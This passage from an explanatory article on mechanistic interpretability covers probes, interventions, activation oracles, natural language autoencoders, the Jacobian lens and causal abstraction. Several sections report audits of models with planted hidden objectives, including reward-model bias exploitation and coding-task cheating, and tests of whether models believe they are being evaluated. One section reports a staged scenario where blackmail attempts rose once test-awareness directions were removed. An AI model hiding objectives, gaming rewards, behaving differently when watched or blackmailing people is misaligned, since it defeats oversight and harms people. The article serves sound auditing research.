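# Approximate causal understanding of neural networks without full reverse-engineering

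## What a rough causal hypothesis about a neural network is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. People design the training procedure, but they don't write the computation it produces, and they can't tell what that computation is just by looking at the billions of weights in a language model. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such networks produce their outputs by studying what happens inside them.

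A rough causal hypothesis about a neural network is the claim that a few internal variables drive some behaviour, and it leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Full reverse-engineering, the most ambitious goal in the field, would explain every step by which the network turns input into output, down to its weights. Every account of a large language model so far leaves parts of the model unexplained, so it is important to know what a partly true account can be trusted for.

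### Activations, directions and interventions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. After layer *n*, the vector at a position equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to *n* added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into scores, called logits, one for each possible next token.

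A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Unlike its weights, they change from one input to the next.

A single MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). That vector is an example of a direction, a line in the space of activations; a subspace has several dimensions. How far an activation lies along a direction is a single number, and one can check whether that number tracks anything, such as whether the text is in French. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve "feature" for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects the related behaviour, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features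 from a large dictionary, on the theory that networks contain more features than neurons. Cammarata disputes this theory in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that most neurons are interpretable as they are.

To learn what an internal quantity does, a researcher intervenes on it by setting its value and letting the rest of the computation run with that value. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing it with its average. An interchange intervention, or swap, replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, to change the network's behaviour.

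### A finished case: addition on a circle

The best-known full reverse-engineering of a neural network was done on a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113 (100 + 20 gives 7). There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such problems, and they trained it on 30% of them. The network first memorised those. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the rest correctly too, a delayed generalisation known as grokking.

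What it had learned looks nothing like school arithmetic. The network places each number on a circle and adds angles:

1. The embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP parts combine these into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and into sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) by the matching identity.
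3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output matrices compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right remainder.
4. The network does all this at five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The fourth step matters because at any single frequency some wrong *c* always scores about 0.998, only slightly below the right answer, but no wrong *c* comes that close at all five frequencies.

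The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency; the rest makes up less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in one frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 with their formulas, the loss (the measure of error in training) rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activations, the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

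However, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out, this account describes what enters and leaves the MLP but not how the neurons get from one to the other. The paper explains this step for a family of related networks, trained modulo 59 with attention held constant. These networks use a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle of the result, so a small change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm for the same task. Each neuron contributes roughly one rectangle to a numerical approximation of an integral, and summing the rectangles performs the doubling.

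A small change of task can stall the analysis. Networks learn multiplication modulo a prime as readily as addition, but their method was poorly understood until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). Earlier analysts had used the Fourier transform that suits addition, which made the network look dense and disordered. The pattern is sparse under the transform that suits multiplication, because the network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

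### Why nobody has done this for a language model

Modular addition was close to an ideal case for reverse-engineering. The network had one layer, one task and, as far as anyone could tell, one mechanism. The researchers could run every possible input, the correct answer had an exact formula, and the mathematics needed to recognise the algorithm already existed. Reverse-engineering the network still took what Nanda and colleagues call "significant amounts of manual effort", and they warned that larger models use more and larger circuits (subsets of a network's components claimed to produce a behaviour).

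Language models have none of those advantages. Nobody can list all their possible inputs or write down a formula for a good reply. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, but the behaviours people worry about unfold over many tokens. The survey reports that current tools fall far short of a comprehensive account.

Two of the groups that had pursued a full account of networks' mechanisms have shifted their efforts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed for full understanding, but over the past year has turned towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, and seven colleagues announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers still dispute whether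 full understanding is attainable, but much interpretability work now proceeds without it.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a language model reads messages from patients and advises whether they need urgent care. A rough causal hypothesis about it might be that a direction in the later layers represents "this patient is in danger", and that its value determines whether the model advises urgent care. This hypothesis names one variable and one effect, but doesn't explain how the network works out the danger from the text or what the thousands of other dimensions are for. It may also hold for most messages and fail for some, whereas the account of modular addition covers all 12,769 questions.

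A rough causal hypothesis about a neural network can contain up to three claims: that the network represents a particular variable, that this variable causes the behaviour being explained, and that nothing else does. Each claim needs different evidence.

Representation is the easiest to show. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians judged hazardous, and trained probes on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case outscored a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the activations represent hazard, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas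 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. A probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 83%. Even if the activations do represent hazard, the model often failed to report it, flagging only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases in its replies.

A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads, because networks also carry plenty of information they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was constant, so it carried no information about the answer. Probes could still read tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and did about equally well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word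 vectors used at the start of training. When those vectors were random instead, probe accuracy was little over 60%. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues deleted the property a probe had found and measured the effect on the task. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

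Showing that a variable drives behaviour requires an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on the features behind a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how heavily the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Over five repetitions, the gap between the two sets of 16 was smaller, with averages of 10.5% and 5.9%, but the order never changed. This suggests that much of what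 a probe reads has little effect on the output.

A variable can take part in a computation even if adjusting it does little to change the result, so anyone who claims that a variable "drives" a behaviour should specify the intervention and the output. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that follows from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no outputs were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang then tested the direction that separates the two answers in Qwen 2.5 7B. On commonsense questions, erasing it removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for its reversed twin, so the direction clearly affects those outputs. Yet pushing the activations along it on the counterintuitive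 questions changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole activation vector from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but this was at layer 27 of 28, where copying the vector is close to copying the answer.

The third claim, that nothing else drives the behaviour, is the hardest to establish. In the modular-addition network, the ten directions passed both halves of the test, since the network failed without them and did better with only them. Results in large models are rarely this clean. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse requests or comply with them, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Redundancy also makes negative results hard to interpret. If an ablation changes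 nothing, the variable may be unused, or another pathway may have compensated for its loss.

Most rough hypotheses therefore consist of the first two claims without the third. Omitting the third is reasonable, but if a second variable also matters, the hypothesis will fail on exactly the inputs where that variable dominates, and we can't tell from the hypothesis which inputs those are.

### What the hypothesis is for, and the order of the work

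*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. We can test a rough hypothesis in the same two ways, by checking whether it predicts what the network will do on new inputs and whether intervening on its variables changes the behaviour as intended.

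A direction can carry information about a model's behaviour without the model using that direction. The information alone is sometimes enough for prediction. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model was about to show a harmful behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in it. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether the model used the direction. But a mere correlation may not hold when the inputs change, so the causal claim is useful even when prediction is the only aim. Changing behaviour always requires the causal claim to be true, and the presence of information doesn't establish that. When Basu and colleagues steered their model along the direction that separated caught from missed hazards, the best setting corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

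Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working. Reverse-engineering takes a network apart and asks what role each part plays. The other way begins with a role and looks for the part that fills it, and work on rough causal hypotheses mostly goes this second way. The steps, which researchers often repeat, are these:

1. Propose a few variables that might drive the behaviour.
2. Write them down, with the rules that link them, as a small causal model, the high-level model.
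3. Find the part of the network's activations that stands for each variable. The rule that pairs them is the alignment map.
4. Swap those parts between inputs and count how often the output changes as the high-level model predicts. That share is the interchange intervention accuracy.
5. Where the hypothesis fails, repair it or restrict it to the inputs on which it holds.
6. Check that a false hypothesis would have failed the same test.
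7. Use the hypothesis on new inputs, to predict the network's behaviour or to change it.

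## Where a first hypothesis comes from

Researchers have to think of a variable before they can test whether it drives a behaviour. They find candidates by listing the algorithms that could solve the task, by comparing activations on inputs that differ in one respect, or, most recently, by using tools that describe activations in words.

### Listing the possible algorithms

The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model might have memorised the answer to this exact question, or it might work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. In the second case, some internal variable should stand for the animal, and changing it from "spider" to "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

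The sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also has more than one route to its answer. Adding inside the brackets first gives 21, then 42, then 49. Multiplying out the brackets gives 8 and 34, which add up to 42, and then 49. Both routes pass through 42, so finding it inside a network is little evidence of which one the network takes, whereas finding 21 would be evidence for the first.

This kind of analysis needs no access to the network, and it supplies rules for how the variables combine, so it predicts what should happen when one changes. But it can only cover algorithms the analyst thinks of. Few people would have guessed that the network Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Some behaviours also don't look like tasks. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and no list of algorithms for answering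 questions would explain that.

### Comparing inputs

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents that a user is in danger. We can write two messages that are identical except that the user has taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol in one and 8,000 mg in the other, run the model on both, and subtract the first set of activations from the second. This cancels much of what the messages share and leaves a candidate for the model's representation of danger. Averaging the differences over many such pairs gives a difference-of-means vector.

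Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they compared a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched control prompt to find a direction for the model's belief that it is being tested. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports that contrasting prompts also helped the auditors pick out relevant groups of sparse autoencoder features, although they still found whole transcripts unwieldy to study this way.

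Comparing a network's activations on two inputs gives a direction at a known place in the network without requiring a theory of the algorithm. However, the difference includes the effects of everything that changed between the inputs. Replacing 1,000 with 8,000 to make a prompt describe something more dangerous also makes the number larger, and a prompt about testing also contains the word "testing". Varying the wording across many prompts reduces this problem but can't guarantee that only one thing differs. The researcher also has to suspect which variable matters before choosing what to vary.

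### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about the original model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

1. Run the original model on a prompt and save its residual-stream activations at one layer, usually halfway through the network.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"
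3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved vector *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length: *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.
4. Let the oracle finish its computation and answer in ordinary language.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. In some they answered questions about the instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others they answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the saved activations.

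The main tests used models with planted secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier one 52%. Methods that used only the models' outputs did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. The oracles had never trained on activations from a model with a secret, and the prompts didn't reveal the secret words, so the 21% is good evidence that they read real information from the activations. But about four in five answers were wrong, and the oracle doesn't indicate which ones, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

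An oracle could also score well by reconstructing the input text from the activations and then answering from the text, which researchers call text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". That sentence doesn't mention Maria's favourite food, so an oracle asked about it can't get the answer by reconstructing the text. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

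*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and finds faults in the standard training data. Its proposed remedies include a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and stronger injection.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without needing a question. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average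 activation, the pair's score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in that position. The researchers therefore start by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbaliser for explanations from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. This reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The summaries may also bias the explanations, because the researchers asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. They acknowledge that this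 prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

Researchers use an NLA by reading its explanations at many tokens and looking for recurring themes. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four transcripts where the model switched to other languages, the explanations also referred to the new language early. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" language, and then found faulty training data that paired English translations of foreign prompts with replies in the original language.

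Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The model had trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent that could only talk to the model and read NLA explanations was able to discover the objective without access to the training data. Giving agents a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help them.

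However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the same documents. When it writes about "reward model biases", it may be using what it learned from them as well as the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the hidden knowledge is in the model either way, but a hypothesis about a particular activation requires the information to come from that activation. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation does contribute.

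### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, involves no second language model. It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's output matrix as though the remaining layers did not exist. This works well near the end of the network but poorly earlier, where the model may use different directions for the same concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this with one extra matrix per layer:

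1. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would change the final layer's residual stream at that position and every later one, *t*′. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*).
2. Average the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix, *J*. The averaging keeps a concept's general tendency to affect what the model says and removes the particular use that one prompt makes of it.
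3. To read an activation *h*, compute softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)), where *W* is the output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. In the Tylenol example, the list at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone" includes "safe" for the 1,000 mg dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the 8,000 mg dose, before the user has asked anything. The lens suggests what the difference between the two messages means inside the model, while subtracting the activations would show only that there is a difference.

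Each token has its own direction, so the researchers can test a readout by swapping one token for another in the activation. For the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Over 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the swapped-in word 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

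Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 appears to calculate the brackets first. In the lens readouts, 21 reached the top of the list around 71% of the way through the network, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Swapping activations between prompts confirmed that these depths matter to the computation.

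The lens also detected planted objectives. In a model with the same kind of reward-model objective as the one in the NLA audit, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of replies, even to neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't find them in the model that had it. Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began answering an ordinary request for a program that checks credit-card numbers, the lens's readouts included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while the readouts for an unaltered model included "code" and "request".

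The J-lens is a matrix multiplication, so it can't invent an explanation, which is an advantage over the verbalising models. However, it gives only single tokens without showing how they relate, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes some of this noise to errors that accumulate as the calculation works backwards through the layers, and modifies the calculation to limit them. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 14.

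Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) announced a further refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's modification and filters out spurious tokens. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate variables more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

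Replications have had mixed results. Nanda's commentary on the original paper, which Anthropic invited, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a model from 2019. That attempt averaged over 30 and then 150 sequences instead of about 1,000, so it is unclear whether the method fails on such a model or the fit was too rough.

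### Invented thoughts

A verbaliser is a full language model, so it is good at producing plausible text. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that an NLA can therefore describe thinking that isn't there, and that nobody can trace an explanation back to the part of the activation that produced it. An auditor might then read that a model suspects it is being tested when its activations contain no such suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle and call it the most worrying concern about their method.

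NLA explanations contain false claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation cited a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentions. The rate of such false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score (FVE) rose, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more truthful explanations.

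The question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One of these oracles gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names for a reply about electronic locks.

Several patterns can help separate true claims from false ones in an NLA's explanations. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak guide to any single claim. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is mostly in the ordinary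 meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the verbaliser and reconstructor.

A claim about what the model believes is harder to check, because there is no text to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations saying that the model believed it was being tested. They changed the conditions and measured whether the explanations changed as expected. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of 50 sampled explanations indicated a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this standard, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met the standard, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Adding the direction from the contrasting prompts about testing raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Making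 prompts more realistic never raised the rate. The explanations therefore seem to track the belief across many transcripts, but that doesn't establish what the model believed in any one of them.

### Why a readout still needs an intervention

As with probes, even a correct readout may name a variable that has no effect on the behaviour in question. In one J-lens experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task was. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The readouts alone gave no reason to expect this difference between tasks.

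A model may also use a variable that the readout doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. The numbers did appear when the researchers asked it how long a line was, and swapping them then changed the answer.

Directions from comparisons need the same scrutiny. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations over varied prompts to obtain a direction for each hidden intermediate. They then split each direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers prevented it from altering the J-lens part later in the computation.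 So most of the direction had little influence of its own on the answer.

The new tools do make interventions easier to devise. With an NLA, a researcher can edit an explanation, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this when Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", changing the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse. About half the time, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An intervention may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer, even if the hypothesis is true.

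In a staged scenario that gives an AI the opportunity to blackmail an executive, J-lens readouts from Sonnet 4.5 included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, along with related directions, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The readouts had revealed something that affects the model's behaviour.

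Researchers using these tools still have to supply the prediction that an intervention will test. The word "spider" in a readout becomes a causal hypothesis only when someone adds a rule, for example that the model looks up the number of legs of whichever animal the variable represents. Under that rule, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the model's answer to 6.

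## Writing the hypothesis as a small causal model and scoring how nearly true it is

The rule about spiders and ants is already a small causal model. It has variables for the question, the animal and the answer, and the animal determines the number of legs. A hypothesis in this form gives a definite prediction for every intervention on its variables, so a researcher can count how many predictions are correct.

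### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for calculating each variable's value from other variables. For example, a two-step method for adding three numbers has the inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, an intermediate variable *S* = *x* + *y*, and the output *T* = *S* + *z*. A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If we set *S* to 8, it stays at 8 whatever *x* and *y* are, but *T* still follows its rule. With the inputs (1, 2, 3), the output is 8 + 3 = 11 instead of 6.

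A neural network is also a causal model by the same definition, since its variables are its activations and its rules are the calculations that its weights specify. We can therefore ask whether the hypothesis, with its five variables, is a correct simplification of a network with perhaps millions.

To answer that, we need an alignment map. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines one that sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and gives each group a function that translates its activations into a value of that variable. Variables that match nothing in the high-level model go into a leftover group.

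Under a rough hypothesis, most of the network's activations are in the leftover group. The high-level model doesn't describe them, but the network still computes them during a test. If *x* + *y* also reaches the output through some of them, intervening on the group for *S* won't have the predicted effect.

Researchers who test a hypothesis with swaps don't have to write the translating functions by hand. They choose a group of activations to represent *S* and run the network on an input. If the input's first two numbers add up to 8, the group's activations count as "*S* = 8". If two inputs with different sums produce identical activations in the group, the hypothesis is false for that location.

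### One swap, worked by hand

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the addition of three numbers to explain how a swap tests a hypothesis like this. Suppose we think that a certain location in a network holds the sum of the first two numbers:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 4, 9), and save the activations at that location.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but put the saved activations in place of the ones that belong there.
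3. Work out what the high-level model predicts. The source gives *S* = 4 + 4 = 8 and the base still gives *z* = 3, so the answer should be 8 + 3 = 11.
4. Compare this with the network's answer.

Neither input has 11 as its correct answer, since the base adds up to 6 and the source to 17. The other simple hypotheses about the location also predict different numbers:

| What the location holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
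|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The second number | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 |
| The third number | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| The first two, summed | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| The first and third, summed | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| The second and third, summed | 13 + 1 = 14 |
| All three, summed | 17 |

Not every pair of inputs separates the hypotheses so well. The 2021 paper's illustration uses the same base with the source (4, 5, 6), and the predicted answer is 12. But the answer would also be 12 if the network added the first and third numbers, or the second and third. That swap alone can't show which two numbers the network added, so a test needs many pairs.

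*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) scores five of these rival high-level models at each layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model trained for the study to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In one model the network has not yet added any numbers, in three it has added two of them, and in the last it has added all three.

### The condition for being exactly right

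For the high-level model to be exactly right, its prediction has to match the network for every intervention that the hypothesis covers. Take any such intervention on the network. We can carry it out, let the network run, and translate the resulting activations into high-level values. Or we can translate the intervention itself into high-level terms, carry it out on the small model, and let that run. If intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network. In symbols, following *Causal Abstraction*:

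τ(Solve(*L*ᵢ)) = Solve(*H*_ω(*i*)), for every allowed intervention *i*

Here *L* is the network (the low-level model), *H* is the high-level model, and *L*ᵢ is the network under intervention *i*. Solve gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. The function τ translates values from the network to the high-level model, and ω translates interventions.

This condition goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which illustrates it with a variable that fails it. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and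 no causal model with only that variable can be right about both diets. A direction in a network could fail in the same way if it combined a quantity that raises the output with one that lowers it.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that the 2017 definition was too loose because it let a researcher choose ω, the translation of interventions, separately from τ, the translation of values. A convenient choice could make two very different models count as equivalent. They instead required τ to determine ω. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, also gives each high-level variable its own separate group of low-level variables, as the alignment map above does.

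The condition covers only allowed interventions because some low-level changes have no high-level counterpart. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a model of 99 voters simplifies to a model of three groups of 33, with one vote total for each group. Showing everyone an advertisement makes sense in both models, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes makes sense only in the first, because the group model doesn't contain individual voters. Likewise, changing just one of the 50 neurons that together stand for *S* doesn't test a hypothesis about *S*.

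### Measuring how far a hypothesis is from the truth

Trained networks rarely meet the exact condition. In their 2021 paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested networks on a hard logic task, deciding how sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" relate to one another. A network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88% of the answers right, and its internal structure partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm the researchers had used to generate the correct answers. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match. Since even the better network matched only partly, researchers need a way to measure how close a match is.

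In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) start with a distance between high-level states, such as the difference between the predicted sum and the actual one, and offer several ways to combine many distances into one number. A cautious researcher can take the largest distance over all interventions and inputs. A researcher who cares about typical performance can average the distance over inputs for each intervention and report the largest average. If small errors are tolerable but large ones are not, a researcher can measure the probability that the distance exceeds a chosen limit.

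They also point out that one high-level intervention can correspond to many low-level ones. Setting a room to 70°F normally means running a heater with a fan. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could give the same average temperature, but that isn't what people mean by setting a room's temperature. They therefore weight each low-level intervention by how likely it is to occur. Swaps partly solve this problem because the activations they insert come from a real run of the network. However, the inserted activations and the network's other activations may still form a combination that no single input would produce.

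*Causal Abstraction* brings these options together in one formula with three choices for the researcher to make:

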